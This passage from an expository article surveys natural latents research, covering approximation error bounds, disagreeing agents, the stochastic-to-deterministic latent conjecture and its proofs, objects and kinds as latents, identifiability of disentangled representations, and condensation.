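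More accurate measurements don't remove this floor. As the correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises toward half a bit, and it drops to zero only when the two measurements are identical. The same half-bit appears with the biased die. A second run of rolls as long as the first halves the variance of our estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the first run was.

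Half a bit is a small part of what the measurements share, which is about 6 bits at a correlation of 0.9999. We can also reduce the problem by rounding the quantity off. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, says only that the rolls approximately determine the die's bias "to reasonable precision". Carol's median is an extreme case of rounding that keeps just one bit of the coin's bias. Coarser rounding makes a variable more redundant but leaves more of the connection unexplained, and whether there is a good compromise depends on the system.

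### Agents who almost agree

The translatability theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of X1 and X2, which two real learners never would. In June 2024, Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that a small disagreement can lead to completely different natural latents.

In his counterexample, a cable carries a million random bits. X1 is the input and X2 is the output. If the cable works, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the million bits are the natural latent. If the cable is broken, X2 is a million new random bits unrelated to X1, so the natural latent is empty. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a million billion) to the cable being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

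The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system with a million bits. Yet X1 is a natural latent for Alice and the empty variable is one for Bob, each with an error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits (a billionth of a bit), so their natural latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages and smaller probabilities make this mismatch as large as we like while the errors go to zero, so a small KL divergence between agents doesn't guarantee that they have similar natural latents.

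Some commenters doubted that this was a defect. Alice and Bob hold opposite beliefs about the cable, so it seems right that they see different patterns in it. One commenter compared them to scientists who read a short paper with a decisive experiment and change their whole theory. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep "working cable" and "broken cable" as separate hypotheses, each with its own concepts, instead of looking for one natural latent that covers both.

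Evidence would also settle this disagreement quickly. If Bob saw the first 100 bits match, he would become as sure as Alice that the cable works. So the example shows that a small KL divergence is not enough to prove that people and AI systems who have seen similar data will have the same concepts, but it doesn't show that their concepts will differ.

One of several repairs Wentworth considered is to use a natural latent built by *resampling*. This means drawing a new copy of each observation from its distribution given the others, and treating the copies as the latent variable. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they usually reveal, but for any one value of the latent, Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what it implies about the cable. In July 2024 he added a proof that this kind of agreement holds in general, though the error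 bound, which he called "mediocre", grows with the number of observations.

An August 2024 post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, shows that if a variable is an approximate natural latent for an average of several models, and remains one however the models are weighted, then it is an approximate natural latent for each model separately. A commenter illustrated the theorem with an investor who averages several models of share prices and uses "market conditions" as the variable. If one model produced random prices, "market conditions" would stop being an approximate natural latent for the average once that model had most of the weight, so the investor would find the problem by varying the weights.

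Neither result gives the theorem Wentworth originally wanted. After *Natural Latents* appeared in 2025, one of its two writers confirmed in a comment under it that they still had no version that tolerates approximate agreement about the observations, though they had ways around the problem "to some extent".

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The weaker version of redundancy defines what Wentworth and Lorell call a *stochastic* natural latent. The stricter version, in which each observation nearly determines the variable's value, defines a *deterministic* one. The simplest way to get a latent that is only stochastic is to attach an unrelated coin toss to an exact natural latent. The result isn't deterministic because neither observation reveals the toss, but it is still stochastic because, once you know one observation, the other tells you nothing more about the toss.

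A commenter gave a more realistic example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror helps you predict almost nothing about your skin. Once you have seen the mirror, you also learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know the exact temperature, so it is only a stochastic latent. But we could replace it with a cruder variable, whether the room is warm or cold, that the mirror and the skin each nearly determine. This works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

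Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* explains why the conjecture seems plausible. Suppose an observation gives us a five-bit estimate of the latent. The first bit is reliable and carries most of the useful information, while the last is mostly noise. If we keep only the reliable bits, we remove most of the randomness and lose little of the useful information.

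In August 2025 the pair announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and said they expected to base nearly all their later work on it. The proof relied on a result from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. There they claimed that if we redraw a latent using only one of the observations, so that it meets one redundancy condition perfectly, its error on the other condition will be at most nine times the original error.

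The claim is false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of work on the proof, which they were studying as a training project. The argument scaled all the errors down towards zero and then used an approximation that is valid when two probabilities are nearly equal. But the scaling shrank both probabilities at the same rate, so if one started at twice the other, it stayed at twice the other, and the approximation never became valid. They also found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and in later counterexamples it could grow without limit.

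Both teams had seen such cases on their computers and taken them for rounding errors. After checking, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a chance of over 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They added corrections to the proof and to the forum version of *Natural Latents*.

The theorems in the paper still hold, because their proofs don't use the faulty step. An earlier version, written about a year before, had stated them for stochastic latents. Wentworth and Lorell rewrote them for deterministic latents because they believed they had proved that nothing would be lost. For almost a year, though, there was no assurance that the rewritten theorems covered every case the stochastic version had covered.

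The evidence still suggested that the conjecture was true. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, compared the best latents of each kind in many small examples. The total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They came close to proving this for two yes-or-no variables that are each evenly split, but did not find a way to prove it in general. Lorell had proved that resampling does work if one measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that treats the two distributions alike.

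Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reported a general proof in August 2026. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A flawless Lean proof can still prove something slightly different from what its author meant. A commenter who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, confirmed that the proof also established that version.

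The proof settles the conjecture in principle, but the constant is so large that the result is nearly useless for real data. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, we would need a stochastic one with an error below 0.00006 bits. Commenters soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which means a stochastic error of 0.001 bits is enough for the same guarantee. The constant can't go below about 1.95, because another commenter found a case that requires one that large. Someone also used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on their number.

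The theorem has to add the errors together. One commenter wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent leaves no more of the connection unexplained than the stochastic one did and its redundancy error is still at most a fixed multiple of the original. This fails even for the two pixels on the lawn. A latent variable that shows the first pixel on a random 1% of days and is blank on the rest explains 1% of the information that the pixels share, with a redundancy error of only 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, and any that explains at least as much has a total redundancy error of at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times larger. The ratio would be even larger if the stochastic latent showed the pixel less often.

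## Objects, kinds and properties as natural latents

The test for a natural latent compares parts of the world, and the choice of parts affects what sort of thing it finds. Patches of one rock share its colour, snapshots of one cup share its shape, and large batches of trees share the general features of trees. Wentworth and Lorell worked through many such cases in their March 2024 post *Natural Latents*, which has the same main title as their later paper.

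### A painted rock and the light on it

Suppose a photograph shows a rock painted a single colour, in plain white light. The observed parts are small, well-separated patches of the rock in the photograph, and the latent is the colour of the paint. As with the bicycle, you can tell the latent from any one part. If nothing else links the patches, both conditions hold.

In the bicycle example, the patches showed the light level separately from the paint, but often a patch mixes the two. Suppose the paint and the light are each white or red, independently and with equal probability, and a patch looks white if both are white and red otherwise. All the patches then share an apparent colour, which passes both tests. The paint fails both. Seeing one patch leaves 0.69 of the paint's 1 bit unknown, and seeing more doesn't help because they all look the same. Even if we know the paint, the patches still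 share 0.5 bits because the same light affects them all. The theory therefore gives the apparent colour from one photograph, which isn't what people usually mean by the colour of a rock.

To get the paint's colour, we have to compare different parts, such as two batches of ten photographs, with every photograph taken on a different day and the light varying independently from day to day. A red rock never looks white, while a white rock looks white on about half of the days. If all ten photographs in a batch look red, the paint is 99.9% likely to be red, so a batch leaves only about 0.006 bits of the paint's colour unknown. The batches are also independent once we know the paint's colour. The theory now gives the ordinary concept, provided the learner already knows that all the photographs show the same rock. A commenter on *Interoperable High Level Structures* (August 2024) described the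 general difficulty that many of an object's features come from outside it, so a learner has to work out which source produced which feature.

The colour of this rock is still not the concept "red". Wentworth and Lorell point out in that post that the patches of a red car share one instance of redness, and nothing in the definition makes it the same kind of property as the redness of an apple. They suggest imagining an object that is the car with some probability and the apple otherwise. If one variable, such as colour, is a natural latent over this object's patches whatever the probability, then it is a natural latent for the car and the apple separately. Both objects' colours are then values of the same variable, and "red" names one of those values. Alternatively, a learner could look for patches of many different objects that all share one latent. Wentworth and Lorell don't know which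 approach is right, or whether a mind should recognise an apple before asking about its colour. They also expect adjectives to differ more between minds than nouns do, because colour and sweetness depend on particular senses.

### One cup at many times

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) uses a simulated teacup made of particles as its example of an individual object. The simulation stores the position and orientation of every particle at every moment, which takes 60 million numbers for 10,000 particles and 1,000 moments. If the cup is rigid, about 66,000 numbers are enough. Most of them give the *geometry*, which is where each particle sits relative to one reference particle. The rest give the *trajectory*, which is how the reference particle moves and turns over time.

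The cup's geometry is a natural latent over snapshots of the cup at widely separated times. Every snapshot shows the geometry, so redundancy holds. Mediation holds if the cup moves so unpredictably that an early snapshot reveals nothing about a late one except the geometry. The cup's trajectory is a natural latent over the particles, each followed for the whole period. Any particle's path reveals the cup's path, but only to someone who already knows the geometry and therefore where on the cup that particle sits.

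Real objects meet these conditions less neatly. A rock that has lain in a garden for years has kept its position as well as its shape, so its shape alone doesn't explain everything the snapshots share. The natural latent would be everything lasting about the rock, including its colour and its place in the garden. That is close to what people mean by "this rock", except that they would still call it the same rock if someone moved it. The 2024 post on natural latents treats a wooden chair in the same way but ignores sound and heat, which link neighbouring parts of the chair. Wentworth and Lorell would treat these as background and ask whether the chair's position and orientation are a natural latent once we know the sound and heat.

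The test can also detect when an object comes into being. In a piston full of gas, the temperature, pressure and density form a natural latent over distant chunks of the gas. If the gas freezes, these three are no longer enough, because the chunks now also share a position and an orientation. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change by this kind of switch, in which different variables become the natural latents.

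The teacup model has trouble with two cups, because the definition gives a single variable that contains both geometries, where people would see two things. It seems natural to separate the cups by their motion, since a cup's handle moves with its own rim and not with the other cup's. The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes a more general method, which looks for components of a summary that are natural latents over different chunks of a system. Wentworth and Lorell use it to describe a circuit as separate wires and transistors.

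### What trees have in common

For a kind, the obvious choice is to compare individual members, but one member can mislead. Nobody could learn from a three-legged dog that dogs usually have four legs. Wentworth and Lorell therefore compare large random batches of, say, 1,000 dogs each. For trees, the latent would be a set of general facts, such as how trunks thicken with height and what share of trees keep their leaves in winter. A batch of 1,000 trees gives that share to within a percentage point or two, so redundancy approximately holds. Mediation holds if the trees in one batch reveal nothing about those in another beyond the general facts. Close relatives would reveal more, so siblings should stay in the same batch. (A weaker redundancy condition, which only requires that we can recover the latent with any one tree left out, avoids the need for batches but gives weaker guarantees.)

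A commenter noted that a few extreme cases dominate the average of quantities like wealth and earthquake size, so even two large samples can have very different averages. For these quantities, the natural latent is the *tail index*, which measures how fast extreme cases become rarer.

The members of a kind can also share far more than anyone knows. Dogs, for example, share a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which hardly anyone has read. People still think of dogs as similar because of some set of general facts, most of which they couldn't list. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why minds organise their knowledge around a quantity they mostly don't know.

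All this assumes that someone can collect 1,000 trees, which seems to require the concept "tree". Their answer is clustering. A standard clustering program repeats two steps until nothing changes: it assigns each item to the nearest group, then recalculates the centre of each group. Suppose six plants are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 14, 16 and 18 metres tall, and the program starts with poor guesses of 0.5 and 1 metre for the centres of two groups. It first puts only the shortest plant in one group and the other five, which average 10.1 metres, in the other. On the next round it puts the three short plants together, and the centres settle at 1 and 16 metres, so the program has separated the shrubs from the trees without any labels.

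An item's label should be a natural latent over its features, because we can identify a tree from its bark, its leaves or its wood alone, and once we know it is a tree, we learn much less about one of these features from the others. The general facts about a group should also be a natural latent over its members, as with the batches.

One commenter replied that this only moves the circularity. To compare animals by their genomes, fur and barks, a learner must already know what matters about dogs. In response, Wentworth compared clustering to a pair of equations:

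x = f(y), y = g(x)

Two equations can each define one quantity in terms of the other. If the second equation is just the first rearranged, they don't determine either quantity. Otherwise they usually have a small number of separate solutions, and the same is true when a group is defined by its members and the members by their group. He agreed that choosing the features is a different problem. For that, he relies on the claim that dogs form the same cluster whatever features a learner uses, as long as the features cover a broad range.

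That reply works for dogs, since genomes and faces identify much the same animals as dogs. It works less well for trees. Plants evolved woody trunks many times, and an apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to the pine it resembles in shape, so clustering by genome and clustering by shape put it in different groups. The theory therefore supports "pine" better than "tree", which is awkward because children usually learn "tree" first.

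The teacup post also contains a small test on real data, using four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. Lorell ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, and knowing one run's labels left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The theory's bounds were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, though these ignored differences in what the two fitted models predicted. The runs agreed well, but the program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held by construction in the fitted models, and the test doesn't show whether it holds for real irises.

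### Sorting drinks by their shortest descriptions

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (July 2024) describes a way to find kinds without choosing features. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and favours the shortest. In the paper's story, the customer and the bartender are both inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves what the customer expected, although neither has seen the other's categories.

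To explain this, Wentworth and Lorell replace probabilities with lengths of programs. A fixed computer reconstructs each drink, written as a string of bits, from a shared string Λ and a private string of its own. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the private strings together are about as short as any description of all the drinks.
- Redundancy: Λ and any one private string are about as short as any description of that drink alone.

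Suppose eight glasses hold the same drink. The recipe takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the ice and bubbles in each glass take another 5,000. Only the recipe satisfies both mediation and redundancy as Λ. With it, describing all eight glasses together takes 41,000 bits, and describing one alone takes 6,000. If Λ were empty, every private string would have to repeat the recipe and the total would rise to 48,000, so mediation would fail. If Λ also described the ice in the first glass, the total would stay the same, but the description of the second glass alone would contain useless bits about the first, so redundancy would fail.

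If the customer finds a string Λ and the bartender finds Λ′, and both meet the conditions, then a short program converts either one into the other:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K is the length of the shortest program, x stands for the drinks, and ε and ε′ are how many bits longer the descriptions are than the shortest possible ones. For a bar with several kinds of drink, the inductors look for groups whose members share a natural latent, with no shared information between groups. If such a grouping exists, it is the only one, because two drinks must be in the same group if they share information and in different groups if they don't. Wentworth and Lorell also think this version avoids the problem of agents who almost agree about probabilities but have very different natural latents.

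The agreement depends on strong assumptions. It requires finding the shortest program, which no computer can do in general. Both inductors must see the same drinks and already divide the bar into separate drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". A reviewer noted that the post has no rigorous example and suggested making one by feeding random strings to a fixed program.

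Real drinks pose a further difficulty because they all share some information. Beer and lemonade are both mostly water and both come in glasses, so strictly they belong in one group. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by assuming that the inductors have background knowledge, so that only what is new about each drink affects the grouping. The grouping is then unique only for learners with the same background knowledge. An inductor that knows nothing about drinks would put them all in one group, while one that already knows what all beers share would separate stout from lager. Wentworth and Lorell guess that background knowledge also consists mostly of natural latents, in which case learners could agree on that knowledge first.

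### A cloud and a chair

The fuzzy edge of a cloud matters little for clouds as a kind, because misclassifying a few wisps of mist hardly changes the general facts about the group. The proof that drinkers agree on a latent also needs only two clear members of the group. Given many separate clouds, the theory should produce something like the ordinary concept.

The theory works much less well for a single cloud. For a minute or so the cloud drifts like a rigid body, so it has a shape and a path. After an hour it has changed shape completely and may have merged with its neighbours, so snapshots that far apart have no geometry in common. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the teacup model doesn't cover non-rigid things. The drinks version doesn't work either, because someone has to separate the clouds first, and a sky of broken cloud may have no correct number of them. Distant patches of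 an overcast sky do share the height and temperature of the cloud layer, much as chunks of gas share a temperature. The theory therefore gives nothing for one cloud over an hour, and for an overcast sky it gives a different concept, the state of the layer.

With chairs, by contrast, the theory fits a single wooden chair well but has more trouble with the kind. A commenter under *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats are alike mainly in that one person can sit on them. Clustering by shape would probably give narrower kinds, such as office chairs, and might group stools with small tables. If the data also showed people using furniture, a learner could notice that they sit on some things and not others, and that the seats are roughly at knee height. Its concept would then be roughly "seat for one", which would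 also include a tree stump where hikers rest.

Wentworth and Lorell defend other human inventions, such as laws, in a similar way. Different police officers and courts enforce the same laws, so an alien could learn the laws by watching any large group of officers and courts. People can change the laws, but only by changing the behavior of many others. They can also build enough vehicles halfway between minivans and pickup trucks to merge the two clusters, but this changes the data, not just how someone sorts it. This is a good reply to the charge that such categories are arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why a mind would group furniture by use instead of by material. The reviewer of the drinks post suspected that the answer depends partly on what the mind cares about.

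### Are objects and concepts the same sort of thing?

In the replies to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, a commenter complained that the 2024 post on natural latents lumped together things that seemed importantly different, such as a particular tree, which is an object, and the concept "tree", which applies to many objects. The commenter later learned that this distinction is elementary in formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, where a name like "Fido" usually stands for an individual and "dog" for a set of individuals. Another commenter agreed, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, by a newcomer to the subject, also argues for a clearer distinction between categories and instances, and proposes testing the theory on balls in general and on one particular ball called Bluey.

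The complaint has some merit, because the definition applies equally to a rock's colour, a cup's shape and the genome that dogs share, and gives no way to tell which of these is an object.

The teacup post, published before the objection, already contains the best answer. Wentworth and Lorell state that the geometry and trajectory describe a single teacup and that the theory needs something more for the category. They add a second level, at which a learner compares the geometries of many objects and finds clusters. "Teacup" names a cluster of geometries, and a verb such as "free fall" names a cluster of trajectories. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, by the same newcomer, treats "this ball" and "balls in general" as two different latents. A mind infers the first from sights and touches, and the second from its experience with many balls. Outside the programme, *Learning Discrete Concepts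 in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly arranges concepts as latent variables at several levels of abstraction.

On this account, a single tree involves three variables: its own lasting shape, a label marking it as a tree, and the general facts about trees. The label connects the individual to the kind. The theory can therefore distinguish objects from concepts, and the criticism that it conflates them applies to the 2024 post's presentation but not to the theory as a whole.

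The theory can express this distinction, but its account of how to find it in data is much weaker. A person still has to decide to compare snapshots for objects and members for kinds. The second level also needs features for comparing geometries, and Wentworth and Lorell call this probably the biggest gap in the model. The drinks version would avoid choosing features, and in *Interoperable High Level Structures* they came to prefer it for nouns. But it puts each item in exactly one group, while ordinary nouns overlap. For example, an orange is a fruit but can also count as a ball. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* leaves open whether the world determines how to divide up such overlapping concepts or each mind does it in its own way.

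## Whether data alone determine the patterns

An orange can be grouped with fruit or with balls. Asking whether the world or each mind determines the grouping involves three separate questions: whether a pattern exists in the data, whether the data are enough to select it over rival patterns, and whether an algorithm can find it with a reasonable amount of computation. A pattern can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

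The two pixels on the lawn share 0.32 bits, so they contain a pattern. But weather isn't the only explanation that fits the photographs. Someone who had never heard of weather could propose that the first pixel is a coin toss and that the second copies it 82% of the time. This gives all four possible pictures the right probabilities. The weather model has five adjustable numbers (how often the sun shines, and how likely each pixel is to be bright in each kind of weather), while the four pictures have only three free probabilities, so many settings of the model fit equally well.

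With a third pixel, the model has seven adjustable numbers, and the eight possible pictures have seven free probabilities. Only one two-valued variable now makes all three pixels independent, and it is the weather, though the data don't show which value to call "sunny". The model is therefore *identifiable*, meaning that the distribution of the data determines its latent variables up to a stated kind of relabelling, which here is a swap of the two values' names.

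Even when the data determine a pattern, it may be too hard to find in practice. For example, suppose each picture in a dataset has 101 black or white pixels. The first 100 are random, and the last is white exactly when an odd number of pixels in a secret set of 50 of them are white. A little over 100 pictures determine the secret set, and a program that treats them as linear equations finds it almost immediately. A network that learns by small improvements makes no progress, because it can't predict the last pixel better than chance until it uses all 50. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* gives this type of problem as an example where the number of training steps grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

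### Rotating the axes

Suppose every photograph in a collection shows one dark rectangle, and two independent latent variables determine everything in the picture: z1 for the rectangle's height and z2 for its width. Both are Gaussian, measured in standard deviations from the average. Their joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2)

which depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the average rectangle. Now define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

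w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

The variable w1 measures the rectangle's size, and w2 measures how wide it is for its height. Since w1² + w2² = z1² + z2², the new variables are also independent Gaussians. For example, a rectangle with z1 = 1.2 and z2 = 0.4 has w1 = 1.13 and w2 = −0.57, and the squares of each pair add up to 1.6. A model that draws w1 and w2, converts them to a height and a width, and then draws the rectangle will produce every photograph with the same probability as the original model, so we cannot tell the two models apart from any number of photographs.

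Both descriptions make sense to people, but every other angle of rotation works too. At 17 degrees, the first variable is 0.96 times the height plus 0.29 times the width, a quantity nobody has a word for.

Gaussian latents are a special case when the data are a linear mixture of the latents. If heights and widths were instead spread evenly over the same range, a plot of the possible rectangles would fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees stands the square on one corner, and the new variables are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be near the middle of its range. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to separate voices recorded by several microphones. However, pixels are not a linear mixture of heights and widths.

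Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this escape fails once the generator can be any function. Let z have two or more independent coordinates with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the latent space to itself for which:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
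- Almost everywhere, each coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z, so ∂fi/∂zj ≠ 0 for all i and j.

The proof builds f from the same rotation. It stretches each coordinate until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the coordinates, and then undoes the stretching. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones, but each mixes all the originals. A generator that first undoes f will turn them into the same images as before.

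The theorem applies to a learner that has only the images and treats all generators alike. A learner that prefers some generators to others can still choose between the two models, but that preference can't come from the images.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of small images, including simple white shapes, toys, cars and computer-drawn rooms. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The random starting point and the strength of one setting often affected the results more than the choice of method, and a lucky start with a poor setting could beat an unlucky start with a good one. The team found no reliable way to identify the successful models without labels. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so the scores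 are mainly of historical interest, but the theorem doesn't depend on network size.

### What can fix the axes

One remedy is to record an extra variable with each image. Suppose the rectangles are tiles from two workshops, and the workshop's name is recorded with each photograph. In the first workshop, height and width both have a variance of 1, so every rotation fits. In the second, width has a variance of 4, so size and elongation have a correlation of 0.6 and are not independent. Height and width, apart from relabellings of each, are the only variables that are independent in both workshops.

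In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this kind that covers nonlinear generators. For two Gaussian latents whose averages and spreads can both change, their theorem requires at least five sufficiently different settings of the extra variable. The recovered axes depend on what varies. If the second workshop had varied the size of its tiles but kept the same range of shapes, the axes would have been size and elongation. This is encouraging for natural abstraction theory because the axes then reflect a fact about the workshops.

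Changes over time can also identify the original variables. If a video shows a rectangle getting wider by 0.5 while its height stays the same, only one of the original variables changes, whereas size and elongation both change by 0.35. A learner that looks for variables that rarely change together will therefore choose height and width. Klindt and colleagues (2021) proved that sparse changes like these are enough to identify the variables under certain conditions. They also measured objects in ordinary videos and found mostly small movements with occasional large jumps, the pattern their theorem assumes.

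A third remedy relies on objects being separate. If each pixel shows only one object, a variable that mixes the position of a dog with the position of a ball will affect pixels in two places, and a learner can rule it out. Brady and colleagues proved in 2023 that this approach can recover each object's variables as a group, but can't separate the variables within a group. Shadows and reflections break the assumption that each pixel shows only one object. In *Interaction Asymmetry* (2025), Brady and colleagues replaced it with a weaker assumption, that parts of the same object affect each other in more complicated ways than parts of different objects do.

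Discrete variables can't be smoothly rotated, but they can still be recombined into different variables with the same distribution. If a and b are independent fair coin tosses, then a and "whether a and b match" also behave like independent fair coin tosses. For hierarchies of discrete variables, Kong and colleagues add conditions on the generating function and on which variables influence which. With these conditions, they can identify each discrete variable up to relabelling if the image preserves all the information in the lowest level of latent variables.

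For text, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports that the internal representation f(x) of a language model trained to predict the next token approximately satisfies

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = ci | x)]i

Here x is the text so far, c stands for the hidden concepts, and A is a fixed matrix. The network's internal numbers are weighted sums of how probable each setting of the concepts is. The proof requires the text to be varied enough. Because A is unknown, someone has to work out which combination of numbers corresponds to which concept. The result is also about words, which people have already sorted.

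All these results assume that particular latent variables generated the data. Researchers usually can't check this for a trained network, but they can more easily check whether a second training run gives the same representation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls consistency across runs *statistical* identifiability and a match with the true latent variables *structural* identifiability. Both definitions allow for some error, since real networks won't meet either exactly. Mind-first research looks for what recurs across networks, so by itself it tests only statistical identifiability.

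Natural latents don't require labels or a particular type of generator, but someone has to divide the data into parts. *Natural Latents* shows that any two natural latents for the same division contain the same information. They can still use different coordinates. For example, if two photographs show the same tile, its height and width are a natural latent between them, and so are its size and elongation, or the nameless mixtures at 17 degrees.

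Sometimes a finer division also determines the coordinates. Every vertical strip through the middle of a tile shows the tile's height and nothing about its width, so the height alone is a natural latent over those strips. Horizontal strips give the width in the same way. The coordinate found therefore depends on the choice of strips, as it depended on the workshop labels before.

### The choice of parts

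Chan, Lang and Jenner made this dependence one of their main criticisms in *Natural Abstractions*. Their example has two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Suppose both are near +10 cm or both are near −10 cm, each with its own small Gaussian jitter. The position of either particle is enough to tell which side they are on, so the side is a natural latent containing 1 bit of information. A physicist might instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector from one particle to the other. The side can still be determined from the centre of mass, but the distance vector depends only on the jitter. If both jitters have the same spread, the two new variables are independent and share no information, so the pattern disappears even though the system is the same.

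They add that copying a variable, or merging several into one, changes what counts as redundant. For example, printing every pixel of a photograph twice would make each pixel's random noise redundant across its two copies, even though the noise is not a feature of the world.

Wentworth replied in a comment that physics provides a preferred division into parts. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to use small patches of space and time. Mixing the states of five distant patches makes no sense, and an animal's senses wouldn't normally deliver them mixed. There are still many ways to describe the inside of a patch, but the choice among them doesn't matter, because mediation and redundancy depend only on the information each part contains.

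One reviewer was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is ordinary physics, even though it mixes the positions of all the particles. The reviewer also noted that if someone mixes patch 1 with patch 2, then patch 2 with patch 3, and so on, every step is local but the final variables are spread across the whole system.

Pixels support part of Wentworth's reply. In a photograph of a white wall, thousands of pixels each reveal the colour of the paint. A program could convert the photograph into a sum of waves, each spanning the whole picture, without losing any information. A single number would then give the average colour, and the others would record only texture and noise, so the redundancy would be gone. Locality gives a reason to prefer the pixels to the waves. A learner may not need to be told which pixels are neighbours. If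 someone shuffled the pixels of a million photographs in the same way, pixels that were originally neighbours would still tend to match better than distant ones, which should be enough to recover most of the layout.

But adjacent pixels in a photograph don't always show things that are close together in the world. One pixel may show the edge of the dog's ear, three metres from the camera, while the next shows a hill ten kilometres away. A branch in front of a trunk also separates pixels that show the same trunk.

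Locality also doesn't determine the size of the parts. On the lawn, single pixels gave a poor natural latent and patches of nine gave a good one. Patches a few millimetres across might share the texture of bark, while patches as large as a garden might share the season, and both divisions are local. This ambiguity may be harmless if the world contains patterns at several scales, but it means a learner has to search over divisions as well as latents.

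The most serious difficulty is that things move. The five-millionth pixel shows fur in one photograph and grass in the next. Across a million unrelated photographs, patches at fixed positions will share the lighting and the general type of scene but not the colour of any particular dog. In the painted rock and teacup examples, someone had already chosen parts of the same object. Physical locality answers the reviewers' two-particle example by ruling out bizarre mixtures, but it doesn't supply the parts that the rock and teacup examples needed. Video would help, because a patch of fur in one frame usually has a close match nearby in the next.

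### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) keeps the search for a unique set of latents but allows many of them at once, each shared by a different group of variables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares the idea to an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The filing system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch. Information that helps with two questions should go in one notebook with both tags, because with two copies the clerk would fetch the same text twice whenever a guest asks both.

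The theory takes as input a list of given variables, which correspond to the questions, and a probability for every combination of their values. Its output is a list of latent variables, each tagged with the givens it helps to reconstruct. Every given must be recoverable from the latents tagged with it. The score for any set of givens is the total number of bits in the latents tagged with at least one of them, counting for each latent only the bits not already contained in more widely shared latents. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the givens in the set, and a *perfect condensation* equals that entropy for every set.

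Jan Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools, and three words are then each chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The table shows how many bits a clerk would fetch under each of three ways of filing the topic.

| Words asked about | Joint entropy | Topic repeated with each word | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only |
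|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement in which all three words share the topic is perfect. Eisenstat's main theorem shows that any two arrangements with scores close enough to the limit must approximately agree, in the sense that a latent combined with all the more widely shared latents above it holds about the same information in both. A natural latent is roughly the simplest case, with one latent for everything the parts share and a private latent for each part.

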